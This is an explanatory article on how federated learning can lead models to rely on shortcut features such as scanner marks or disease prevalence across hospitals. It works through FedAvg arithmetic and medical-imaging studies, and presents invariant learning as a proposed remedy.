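# Shortcut learning across heterogeneous clients and invariant learning as a remedy

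## Training one model on data that stays with many clients

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. These parties, called clients, may be phones, companies or hospitals. Each client computes changes to the model on its own data, and a central server combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues widened it to include organisations in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). A federation of organisations typically has between 2 and 100 clients, nearly all of them always online. A federation of phones can include billions of devices, each of which will probably take part only once.

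Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that the total number of patients may be large, but their records are spread across many health systems and are hard to combine. Federated learning lets hospitals train one model without moving the records, which helps protect patients. The model can still rely on features that predict the diagnosis at the participating hospitals but fail elsewhere. One proposed remedy is invariant learning, a family of training objectives that favour features whose relation to the label stays the same across sites.

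### One round of training

For example, three hospitals might want to train a classifier that takes a chest X-ray and outputs the probability of pneumonia. Hospital A has 5,000 labelled images, B has 3,000 and C has 2,000. The classifier is a neural network, which is in effect a fixed program plus a long list of numbers. These numbers are the parameters, written *w*, and training adjusts them.

In Avent and colleagues' template, a round of training begins when the server chooses the clients. It can choose all of them if they are three hospitals, but if they are phones, it samples from those that are idle, plugged in and on wi-fi. The server sends the chosen clients the current *w* and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data and returns only an update, so no image leaves a hospital. The server combines the updates into a new *w*, and the next round starts.

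Inside the hospital, the program takes a small batch of images and computes the loss, a number that grows as the predictions depart from the labels. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One such shift is a local step. If each hospital goes through its images once per round in batches of 50, Hospital A takes 100 local steps, Hospital B takes 60 and Hospital C takes 40. The standard algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues named FedAvg (for federated averaging), then takes a weighted average of the results:

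$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w^{k}_{t+1}$ denotes client *k*'s parameters after its local steps, $n_k$ is the number of examples it holds, and $n$ is the total. In the running example, the new model's parameters are 0.5 times A's plus 0.3 times B's plus 0.2 times C's.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks can work well or badly, depending on where their training started. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting points, and the average of the two performed badly. When both networks began from the same starting point, the average did better than either network on the full training set. FedAvg depends on this effect, since every client begins each round from the same *w*.

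Working federations follow this procedure closely. Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, used brain scans from 512 cases at three sites, with 380 cases for training and validation and 132 for testing. They trained the network for 50 rounds, with one pass over the local data per round. More passes per round made performance drop abruptly, which they think may reflect FedAvg's sensitivity to differences between the sites' data.

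### What the average optimises

The quantity that FedAvg tries to minimise is a weighted sum of the clients' losses:

$$f(w) = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w), \qquad F_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{P}_k} \ell(x_i, y_i; w)$$

$F_k$ is the average loss over client *k*'s own examples $\mathcal{P}_k$, where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label and $\ell$ is the loss on that one example. The $n_k$ in the weight cancels the $n_k$ in the average, leaving the mean loss over all 10,000 images, as if they were stored together. Minimising the mean loss over all the training data, regardless of which features the model uses to do so, is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the default in machine learning. If client *k*'s data come from a distribution $P_k$, the federation runs ERM on the mixture $\sum_k (n_k/n) P_k$.

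If every client takes part and takes a single local step on its whole dataset, the averaged model is exactly what one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled images would produce. With more local steps, each hospital's model moves towards the one that suits its own patients before the server averages them, which slows convergence when the clients' data differ. The objective is still the average loss over the pooled data. A federation can also choose other weights, such as equal ones, so that Hospital C counts as much as Hospital A. With either weighting, a feature helps the objective to the extent that it lowers the average loss, regardless of why it predicts the label.

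### How clients' data differ

The data of each client $k$ have a joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P_k(x, y)$, which factors as $P_k(y)\,P_k(x|y)$ or as $P_k(x)\,P_k(y|x)$. *Demystifying the Effects of Non-Independence in Federated Learning* (2021) compactly sets out the usual classification of differences between clients, which is based on which factor changes from client to client.

- **Label prevalence**, $P_k(y)$. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).
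- **Input appearance**, $P_k(x)$, with the same relation of label to input. In the multiple sclerosis federation, one site's scans came from machines by three manufacturers, while the other two sites used only Siemens machines.
- **The relation of label to input**, $P_k(y|x)$ or $P_k(x|y)$. Patients with the same disease may present differently: *A Comprehensive Survey of Federated Transfer Learning* (2024) gives the case of diabetics whose other health characteristics vary from one hospital to the next. Labelling practice can have a similar effect. Curators labelled one set of X-rays in the pneumonia study by hand, and an automatic text-reading system labelled the NIH set, so two identical images could carry different labels.

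The terminology is inconsistent. *FedBN* (2021), for example, uses "feature shift" both for a change in $P_k(x)$ alone and for a change in $P_k(x|y)$, which can have different consequences for what a model should learn. Clients also hold different amounts of data, but this need not hurt performance. Kurian, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging*, found that one large site plus several small ones did better than sites of equal size.

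### Cows, camels and shortcut features

The standard example of shortcut learning is an image classifier that relies on the background to identify an animal. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran pictures of cows through a commercial image tagger. It tagged a cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this into a thought experiment in which a network has to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most of the camels stand on sand, so the network can get most pictures right by classifying the landscape.

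Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. Each country is an environment, meaning a distribution that generates data, such as a site or a set of conditions. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in every environment under consideration. The green background is a shortcut feature because its relation to the label holds in the training data but changes or vanishes in other environments. This unstable statistical relation is called a spurious correlation.

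Clients and environments may not match one to one. *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization* (Bai, Bagchi and Inouye, 2023) models each client's data as a mixture of environments, with proportions specific to that client. A large hospital with two very different scanners may have data from two environments, and two clinics with the same equipment and similar patients may share one.

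Low training loss does not show which of the two kinds of feature a model has learned, because both lower it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify the images correctly: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the training images indicates that shape is the intended rule. All three rules also work on a test set drawn from the same distribution, so the usual check on held-out data cannot show which one a model has learned. A small fully connected network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule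 that passes tests on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They also argued that larger datasets do not remove the opportunities for shortcuts, so a federation should not be expected to solve the problem through size alone.

A model can even reach a lower training loss by using the shortcut. In a numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a quantity $X_1$ causes the target $Y$, with noise of variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$, with noise of variance 1. $X_2$ is the shortcut, like the pasture. On equal amounts of data from the two environments, the best predictor that uses $X_1$ alone has a mean squared error of 15. Least squares on both features puts a weight of 15/16 on $X_2$ and reduces the error to 15/16. In a new environment where $X_2$ no longer follows $Y$, this predictor's error has no upper limit.

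Medical images also contain features that a model can use as shortcuts. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology* lists surgical clips, text printed on the image and the noise pattern of a particular scanner. In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. They measured the pneumonia classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it; guessing gives 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave 0.861. A network trained on pooled images from both systems reached 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is based on only 39 cases of pneumonia, and Zech and colleagues could not rule out other causes for the drop. They pooled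 the images centrally, but FedAvg is designed to minimise the same average loss.

### Participating clients and new ones

A federated model can generalise to new data from clients that took part in training, such as a participating hospital's next patients, or to clients that did not take part, such as a hospital deciding whether to install the model. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) defines a separate measure for each. The out-of-sample gap is the loss on new data from participating clients minus the loss on their training data. The participation gap is the loss on clients that never took part minus the loss on new data from those that did. Measuring both requires holding out some clients entirely, say 20%, and then holding out some of the data from every remaining client.

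Yuan and colleagues found participation gaps in all six image and text tasks they tested. Many experiments create artificial clients by dividing a central dataset so that each client gets a different mix of labels, and they found that this method can hide the gap. On handwritten digits, the artificial clients differed more in their labels than real writers did, but the participation gap was much smaller than with the real writers, who also differed in their handwriting.

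Their framework assumes that new clients come from the same population as the old ones, so the gap closes as more clients join. A hospital that replaces its scanners, or one that serves quite different patients, may fall outside that population. Bai and colleagues therefore group a change of equipment at a participating hospital with the arrival of a new hospital, because both expose the model to an environment that was not in its training data.

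Published results mostly measure how well a shared model works at the sites that trained it. At one site of the multiple sclerosis federation, Hindawi and colleagues compared the shared model with one trained on that site's data alone. The shared model scored 0.80 on the Dice measure, which rates the overlap between predicted and true lesions from 0 to 1, and the local model scored 0.88. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* reports that the shared model roughly matched the best local model at each of two University of Florida centres. Neither comparison shows how the shared model would perform at a hospital that took no part in training. Of the 68 studies in the 2026 review *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, 12 tested on external data. Of the 22 in another 2026 review, *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, 6 tested on a held-out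 site or external data, and one tested on data from a later period. Most theoretical analyses also leave out new sites, according to *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025). They treat only the out-of-sample gap, which is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on unseen data from the same clients.

### Two measures of accuracy

Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from environments that differ from those seen in training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets for measuring it. One dataset is a tumour-detection task with tissue slides from five hospitals, where the model trains on some hospitals and is tested on another. Out-of-distribution accuracy is most informative when compared with accuracy on new data from the training environments. In the camera-trap experiments of Beery and colleagues, a classifier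 misidentified 19% of animals at locations it had trained on and 41% at new locations in the same region, with the same species.

Such a drop shows that something failed to carry over, without showing what. Worst-group accuracy is more pointed. The evaluator names a suspected shortcut attribute, divides the test data into groups by every combination of label and attribute, and reports the lowest accuracy among them:

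$$\min_{(y,a)} \Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid y, a)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $a$ the attribute. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water and land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network of the time, trained by ERM, got 97.3% of test images right on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

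A model's overall accuracy can be far higher than its accuracy on some groups of patients. In the X-ray data of Zech and colleagues, a model that labeled every Mount Sinai image as pneumonia and every NIH image as clear would be correct about 81% of the time, but it would be wrong about every NIH patient with pneumonia and every Mount Sinai patient without it.

Work on spurious correlations still usually measures success by worst-group accuracy, but a high score protects only against the spurious attribute someone has identified. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested what happens when the make-up of the smallest group changes, for instance to different bird species. PDE, a method that had the best worst-group accuracy on the original bird images by a small margin, lost about 34.7% of that accuracy after the change.

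## How differences between clients create, cancel or hide shortcuts

FedAvg's objective is the average loss. Whether this objective favours a shortcut depends on how the shortcut's relation to the label varies between clients. Three small examples show the main possibilities. Each has two clients of equal size and a label of 0 or 1. Every image contains a possible shortcut and a shape that agrees with the label 75% of the time at every client. The errors of the two features are independent.

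Suppose the model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. A feature has the value +1 when it points to label 1 and −1 when it points to label 0. All weights start at zero, so at first the model gives every image a probability of one half. Each client takes one gradient step on all its data, and the server averages the results. At client *k*, the step changes a feature's weight by

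$$\Delta_k = \eta\,(a_k - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where $a_k$ is the share of the client's images on which the feature agrees with the label and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. The weight on shape therefore grows by $0.25\eta$ at every client.

### Shortcuts that point the same way

Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time at one client and 80% at the other, and both labels are equally common. Colour alone then classifies 85% of the pooled training images correctly, while shape alone classifies 75%. The clients raise the weight on colour by $0.4\eta$ and $0.3\eta$, an average of $0.35\eta$, so colour gains weight faster than shape from the start.

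More training does not correct this. In the pooled data, colour is right for 85% of images and shape for 75%, so the best classifier that has both features follows colour whenever they disagree. In a new environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, that classifier is right for 10% of images, while one that used shape alone would still be right for 75%.

Each client would have learned this shortcut on its own. In the data, only the difference between 90% and 80% indicates that colour is unstable, and averaging discards that difference.

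### Shortcuts that point in opposite directions

If colour instead agrees with the label 90% of the time at one client and 10% at the other, the first client raises the weight on colour by $0.4\eta$ and the second lowers it by the same amount, so the average change is zero. Colour matches the label in half of the pooled images, which is no better than guessing, and the shared model relies on shape. A model trained at either client alone would have relied on colour, scoring 90% on that client's data and 10% on the other's.

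In *Every Client Is an Environment*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of cancellation on traffic data from Los Angeles. They simulated 30 clients with 2,000 samples each. The model forecast traffic from two inputs: the average of recent readings, and an artificial input equal to the true answer multiplied by a factor $c_k$, plus noise. The factor was $\bar{c} + \delta$ for half the clients and $\bar{c} - \delta$ for the other half. After 60 rounds, they measured how much of the shared model's weight was on the artificial input, on a scale from 0 to 1.

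With $\delta$ fixed at 0.5, the weight on the artificial input grew roughly in proportion to the average factor $\bar{c}$. When $\bar{c}$ was zero, the weight stayed near zero, even with $\delta$ raised to 1.5, which made the false relation within each client much stronger. Models that the clients trained alone relied on the artificial input throughout. But cancellation protects only the shared model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Personalized Federated Learning with Spurious Features* that fine-tuning the shared model at one client can bring the shortcut back.

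This pattern is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within subgroups disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. *FedCFA* (2024) tries to correct the paradox by altering the clients' training examples to resemble the global data more closely. This is sensible when the global data contain no shortcut, but sometimes a shortcut exists only in the global data.

### A mark that identifies the client

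Suppose the clients are two hospitals, and each hospital's scanner leaves its own mark on every image. Within one hospital, the mark doesn't help predict who is ill, because every image has it. But 80% of the patients at the first hospital have the disease, compared with 20% at the second. In the pooled data, predicting illness whenever an image has the first hospital's mark is therefore right 80% of the time, which is more accurate than predicting from shape.

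FedAvg can learn this rule even though neither hospital's data contain it. A logistic regression has an intercept, a constant that it adds to every image's sum. The first hospital's step raises the intercept by $0.3\eta$ because most of its patients are ill, and the second hospital's step lowers it by $0.3\eta$, so averaging cancels the changes. The mark has the value +1 at the first hospital and −1 at the second, and it agrees with the label 80% of the time at both. Both hospitals therefore raise its weight by $0.3\eta$, and averaging keeps the whole increase.

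The best classifier for the pooled images assigns labels without using shape. At the first hospital, the odds of disease are 4 to 1 before considering shape, and a shape that suggests health divides them by only 3, so illness remains more likely. The classifier therefore labels everyone at the first hospital ill and everyone at the second healthy. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. Its accuracy would be 20% at a third hospital with the first one's scanner but a disease prevalence of 20%.

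It can be reasonable for a model to take prevalence into account, as doctors do. But this model infers prevalence from the scanner, and another hospital can have the same scanner and a different prevalence.

### Global and client spurious correlation

Németh, Fanì and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Driven Learning*, proposed a pair of measures for spurious correlation in a federation. Both start from the same score for a dataset *D* with labels *Y* and a suspected shortcut attribute *A*:

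$$\Delta_{SC}(D) = \frac{2\,I(Y;A)}{H(Y)+H(A)}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, and $I(Y;A)$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. The score is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Global spurious correlation is the score on the union of all the clients' data. Client spurious correlation is the average of the *K* clients' own scores:

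$$\text{GSC} = \Delta_{SC}\Big(\bigcup_k D_k\Big), \qquad \text{CSC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \Delta_{SC}(D_k)$$

When both labels are equally common and so are both colours, each entropy is 1 bit and the score depends only on the agreement rate *a*:

$$\Delta_{SC} = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

Colour that agrees with the label 90% of the time scores 0.53. Agreement of 10% gives the same score, because colour that disagrees with the label 90% of the time is just as informative. Agreement of 80% gives 0.28, and 50% gives 0. A mark on every image from one hospital also scores 0 within that hospital, because it has no entropy and so carries no information about the label.

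| Example | Accuracy of the shortcut alone on pooled data | First averaged step (shape: 0.25η) | Global score | Client score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees 90% and 80% | 85% | 0.35η | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Colour agrees 90% and 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Scanner mark, prevalence 80% and 20% | 80% | 0.30η | 0.28 | 0 |

The global score does not detect colours whose link to the label reverses between clients, though these colours would mislead any client that trained alone. The scanner mark misleads the shared model, but the client score does not detect it, and neither would hospitals that each checked their own data for shortcuts.

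Even together, the two scores do not identify which attributes are shortcuts. Shape scores 0.19 on both because it also predicts the label, so someone has to decide beforehand which attribute is suspect. The client score is also a plain average across clients, so it can be low even when a few clients have a strong shortcut. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time at two clients and is uninformative at 48 others, the client score is only 0.02.

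The scores also do not predict how much accuracy a model will lose. Németh and colleagues trained the same network on pooled versions of several datasets and measured the gap between its average and worst-group accuracy. At the same global score of 0.16, the gap was 5.3 percentage points on generated pictures of dogs and 3.2 points on coloured digits. The gap was also 5.3 points on another set of dog pictures, which had a global score of zero but unequal numbers of the two breeds. A low worst-group accuracy can therefore have causes other than a spurious correlation.

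### When the model can recognise the client

A shortcut that cancels in the pooled data is harmless only if the model cannot tell which client an image comes from. In the opposite-direction example, suppose each client's images also carry that client's own scanner mark. A network with a hidden layer can combine colour with the mark and learn that red means label 1 when the first mark is present and label 0 when the second is present. This rule is right for 90% of the images at both clients, while shape is right for 75%, so minimising the average loss favours the combined rule.

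A logistic regression on colour and mark as separate features cannot represent that rule, because its weight on colour has the same sign for every image. The shared model of Liu and colleagues was similarly limited, because it was a single direction over two numbers, neither of which identified the client. Their result shows that opposite shortcuts cancel in a simple model, but not whether they would cancel in a large network.

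The global score does not reveal the combined rule unless someone recodes the attribute. The score is 0 when the attribute is "red", but 0.53 on the same images when the attribute is "the colour that goes with label 1 at this client". At a new client, a model that has learned the combined rule will apply the colour rule of whichever old client the new images resemble, whether or not that rule holds there.

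Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, they found that, on average, about 36 were each enough on their own to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. The metal tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right were especially informative, but the network could identify the system without them.

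In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared four public collections of chest X-rays. A network trained on only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image identified the image's collection 73% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers also examined networks trained only to detect disease. A simple linear classifier using these networks' internal representations could tell any two collections apart almost perfectly, including collections the networks had never trained on. The same representations gave only 70–80% accuracy in detecting disease.

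### Evidence from pooled X-rays

Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study, described in the previous section, is close to a natural version of the scanner-mark example. The network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 when tested on the two systems together, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Networks trained and tested on a single system scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH. Training on both therefore hardly improved the ranking of patients within either system. Most of the apparent gain came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients.

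To test the role of prevalence directly, they drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each system varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both systems | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
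| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more unequal the prevalence, the better the network did on new images from the systems it was trained on, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. Performance at Indiana may have got worse, but this is less certain because there were so few cases of pneumonia there that the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.552 to 0.730 for the network in the top row and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one).

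Németh and colleagues' global score for the hospital system in the most unequal set is only 0.07. The disease is rare, so the label has little uncertainty that knowing the hospital could remove, while the hospital's own entropy of 1 bit enlarges the denominator. A low score therefore does not rule out a shortcut in a federation that screens for a rare disease.

Compton and colleagues studied what happens when a hospital adds a second hospital's data to its own. They used the four X-ray collections and nine labels, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and "no finding", which gave 108 combinations of first hospital, added hospital and label. For each combination, they trained one network on the first hospital's data alone and another on data from both, then tested both on new images from the two hospitals. To measure worst-group accuracy, they grouped patients by hospital and by whether they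 were sick or healthy.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 combinations, or 43%, even though it made the training data more like the test data. With the total number of images held constant, the figure rose to 51%, so part of the benefit of a second hospital came from the extra images.

They then checked whether the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut. If so, accuracy should rise for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and healthy patients at the other, since the hospital alone is enough to classify them correctly, and fall for everyone else. Of the 47 combinations that got worse, 37 showed both changes. For most diseases, the lower the prevalence at the added hospital relative to the first, the worse the effect on the weakest group.

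This is good evidence that the network used a shortcut, though other causes may have contributed. Adding a hospital with little disease makes a network less likely to call any image positive, so it misses more sick patients even if it cannot recognise the hospital. Compton and colleagues also note that the collections may label the same disease differently. The effect also depended on the disease. Adding a second hospital nearly always helped with detecting an enlarged heart but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see.

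Equalising disease prevalence between hospitals helped, but not always. Compton and colleagues discarded images of healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the rates matched. In the 47 combinations where adding the second hospital had done harm, balancing was better than leaving the data unbalanced in 45, but better than using one hospital alone in only 33. In the 61 combinations where the second hospital had not done harm, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it discarded data.

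Both studies pooled the images in one place, so neither measured how strongly local steps and averaging would change the result.

The problem can also arise inside a single client. A network trained by Zech and colleagues distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% among inpatients and 32.8% among emergency patients. *FedSPM* (2026) reports a similar mixture in Fed-ISIC2019, a collection of 23,247 skin images from six clinical centres with different imaging protocols and different proportions of each diagnosis. Methods that allow for several kinds of data within one centre generally did better on this collection than methods that do not. As in the scanner-mark example, both the imaging and the diagnosis rates vary, but the accuracies that *FedSPM*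 reports do not show whether its models used the imaging differences to predict diagnoses.

### How one client's bias reaches the others

A shared model can introduce a shortcut at a client where a model trained only on local data would not have learned it. Suppose there are three clients of equal size, and shape agrees with the label 75% of the time at each. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time at two of them and is uninformative at the third. In the pooled data colour is right 76.7% of the time, slightly more often than shape, so the best shared classifier uses colour. Its accuracy at the third client is 50%, while a model trained on that client's data alone would have reached 75% by using shape.

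In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) observed a similar effect in American census data. Their 51 clients were the 50 states and Puerto Rico, each with 1,000 training examples, and the inputs included each person's sex and race. They measured bias by the equalised-odds gap, which is the largest difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions among people with the same true label. For income predictions, the average gap between the sexes was 0.146 when clients trained alone, 0.177 when one model trained on the pooled data and 0.198 with FedAvg. Accuracy rose from 73.8% for clients alone to 78.5% with FedAvg, so a client that looked only at accuracy would have had reason to join.

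The average across clients hides opposite effects. Clients with the largest gaps when trained alone tended to get a fairer model from the federation, and those with the smallest gaps tended to get a less fair one. To find the cause, Chang and Shokri removed one client's update at a time from each round's average and recalculated the gap at the other clients. Updates from the most biased clients widened the gap at other clients throughout training.

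Chang and Shokri also found where the model stored this bias. Only 104 of its 1,792 parameters connected directly to the input for sex, and local training at a biased client enlarged them. When they multiplied those parameters by 0.1 in the finished model, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.05 and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it was easy to do because sex was a separate input. With an X-ray, researchers don't know in advance of any small set of parameters that responds to the scanner's mark.

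Chang and Shokri conclude that the federated algorithm itself adds bias, because pooled training on the same data gave a smaller fairness gap. Measured by equalised odds, pooled training gave a smaller gap in three of the seven combinations of task and attribute that they report. In the other four, the gap under FedAvg was about the same as under pooled training or slightly smaller, and it was smaller than when clients trained alone. A fairness gap is also different from reliance on a shortcut. If sex predicted income equally well in every state, it would count as an invariant feature, and the gap would remain.

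Harm can spread between clients without any shortcut. Selialia, Chandio and Anwar (2024), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Devices*, divided a standard set of small photographs among five clients, with equal shares of every class, and added visual noise to the images at two of them. With moderately strong noise, the shared model's accuracy on its worst class fell from 72% to 48% at the noisy clients and from 72% to 61% at the three clean ones. A drop in accuracy at one client after it joins a federation is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself prove that the client has acquired another client's shortcut.

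### Federated fine-tuning of pretrained models

Clients increasingly start from a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data. Each client then trains only an adapter, which is a small set of added parameters, and the server averages the adapters. Starting from a foundation model does not rule out shortcuts. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title partly on attempts to predict the medical centre from the models' numerical representations of tissue images. If a representation reveals the centre, an adapter can use it as a ready-made client mark.

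Language models can also pick up incidental features during fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit and then gave more right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics. The model was trained centrally on a single dataset, but if many clients' texts leaned the same way, the arithmetic of the same-direction example suggests that averaging would preserve the drift.

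Averaging may also fail to cancel opposing biases. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, argue that conflicting updates can interfere and leave the shared model more biased than any single client's. They classify possible failures but report no experiment. Cancellation can fail, for example, in low-rank adaptation, a common method in which an adapter is the product of two small matrices. Suppose each matrix is a single number, with one client's adapter equal to 2 × 0.5 = 1 and another's equal to 1 × (−1) = −1. The two products average to zero. If the server averages the factors separately, it gets 1.5 × (−0.25) = −0.375, so some of the second client's bias remains.

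Such a failure would be hard to notice. Oh and Bui reviewed twelve benchmarks and found that the federated ones mostly measure system performance and give little insight into the model's behaviour. The benchmarks for centralised learning test behaviour, but they need more access than a federation's privacy rules allow. Even a simple check for the scanner-mark shortcut requires information that no single client has. The clients would have to report how many images they hold for each combination of label and scanner, and someone would have to add up the counts.

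## What invariant learning assumes about the clients

Invariant learning uses the differences between clients, which averaging discards, to find stable features. Features are stable if the label's distribution conditional on them is the same in every environment, so two patients with the same values of these features have the same probability of disease whichever hospitals they attend.

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the features that a model extracts from an input $x$. Arjovsky and colleagues require that, for any two environments $e$ and $e'$ and any value $h$ that $\Phi$ takes in both,

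$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

When the label is 0 or 1, each side is the probability of label 1. For the usual loss functions, the condition means that a single classifier on top of $\Phi$ is optimal in every environment.

In the earlier example, an image whose colour points to label 1 has that label with probability 0.9 at one client and 0.8 at the other, so colour fails the condition. Shape passes because the corresponding probability is 0.75 at both clients. A $\Phi$ that maps every image to the same value also passes here, because the labels are equally common at both clients, but it gives no information about the label. Invariant learning therefore selects the most accurate predictor among those that pass.

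### Why direct causes give stable predictions

The idea comes from work on finding causes in data. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the assumption that a fixed rule produces the target from its direct causes and some noise:

$$Y = g(X_S, \varepsilon)$$

Here $X_S$ stands for all the direct causes, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of them and has the same distribution in every environment. Suppose the target is a lung disease with two direct causes, smoking and dust. A new environment may change how many people smoke, how smoking relates to income, or how doctors treat the symptoms. None of this alters $g$ or $\varepsilon$, so among people with the same exposure $x$ to smoke and dust,

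$$P_e(Y=1 \mid X_S = x) = P(g(x,\varepsilon)=1)$$

and the right-hand side is the same in every environment. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) gives this proof and adds that the prediction stays stable if it also uses variables that the target does not affect, since these carry no further information about the target.

The prediction can fail if it leaves out a direct cause. Near a mine, more smokers inhale dust, so the risk among smokers is higher there, even though the risk for each combination of smoking and dust is the same everywhere. A prediction based on indirect causes can fail too. If dust caused the disease only by inflaming the lungs, a drug that prevented the inflammation would change the relation between dust and disease, but not the relation between inflammation and disease.

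Peters and colleagues turned this into a search procedure, invariant causal prediction. It tests every subset of the features for a stable relation to the target and keeps only the features shared by all the subsets that pass. In one of their examples, the target was a gene's activity, which varied more in experiments that knocked out other genes than in ordinary conditions, so the empty subset failed. Among samples in which a second gene was equally active, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only that gene passed.

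Arjovsky and colleagues changed the procedure of Peters and colleagues in two ways. The original procedure needs a list of meaningful variables, which pixels are not, so they let the model learn $\Phi$. They also compare only averages instead of whole distributions, which allows the amount of noise to vary between environments. In their numerical example, the best prediction from the cause $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ itself in both environments, while the best prediction from the effect $X_2$ alone is $0.95X_2$ in one and $0.98X_2$ in the other. The errors of the $X_1$ prediction vary more in one environment than in the other, so it would fail the stricter test of Peters and colleagues.

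### When the label causes the features

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. In one graph common in this literature, the invariant feature has an arrow to the label, and the label has an arrow to the shortcut. The environment also has an arrow to the shortcut, which is why the shortcut's relation to the label varies. The invariant feature and the shortcut both have arrows to the observed input. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives book reviews as an example, since the text of a review influences whether readers find it helpful.

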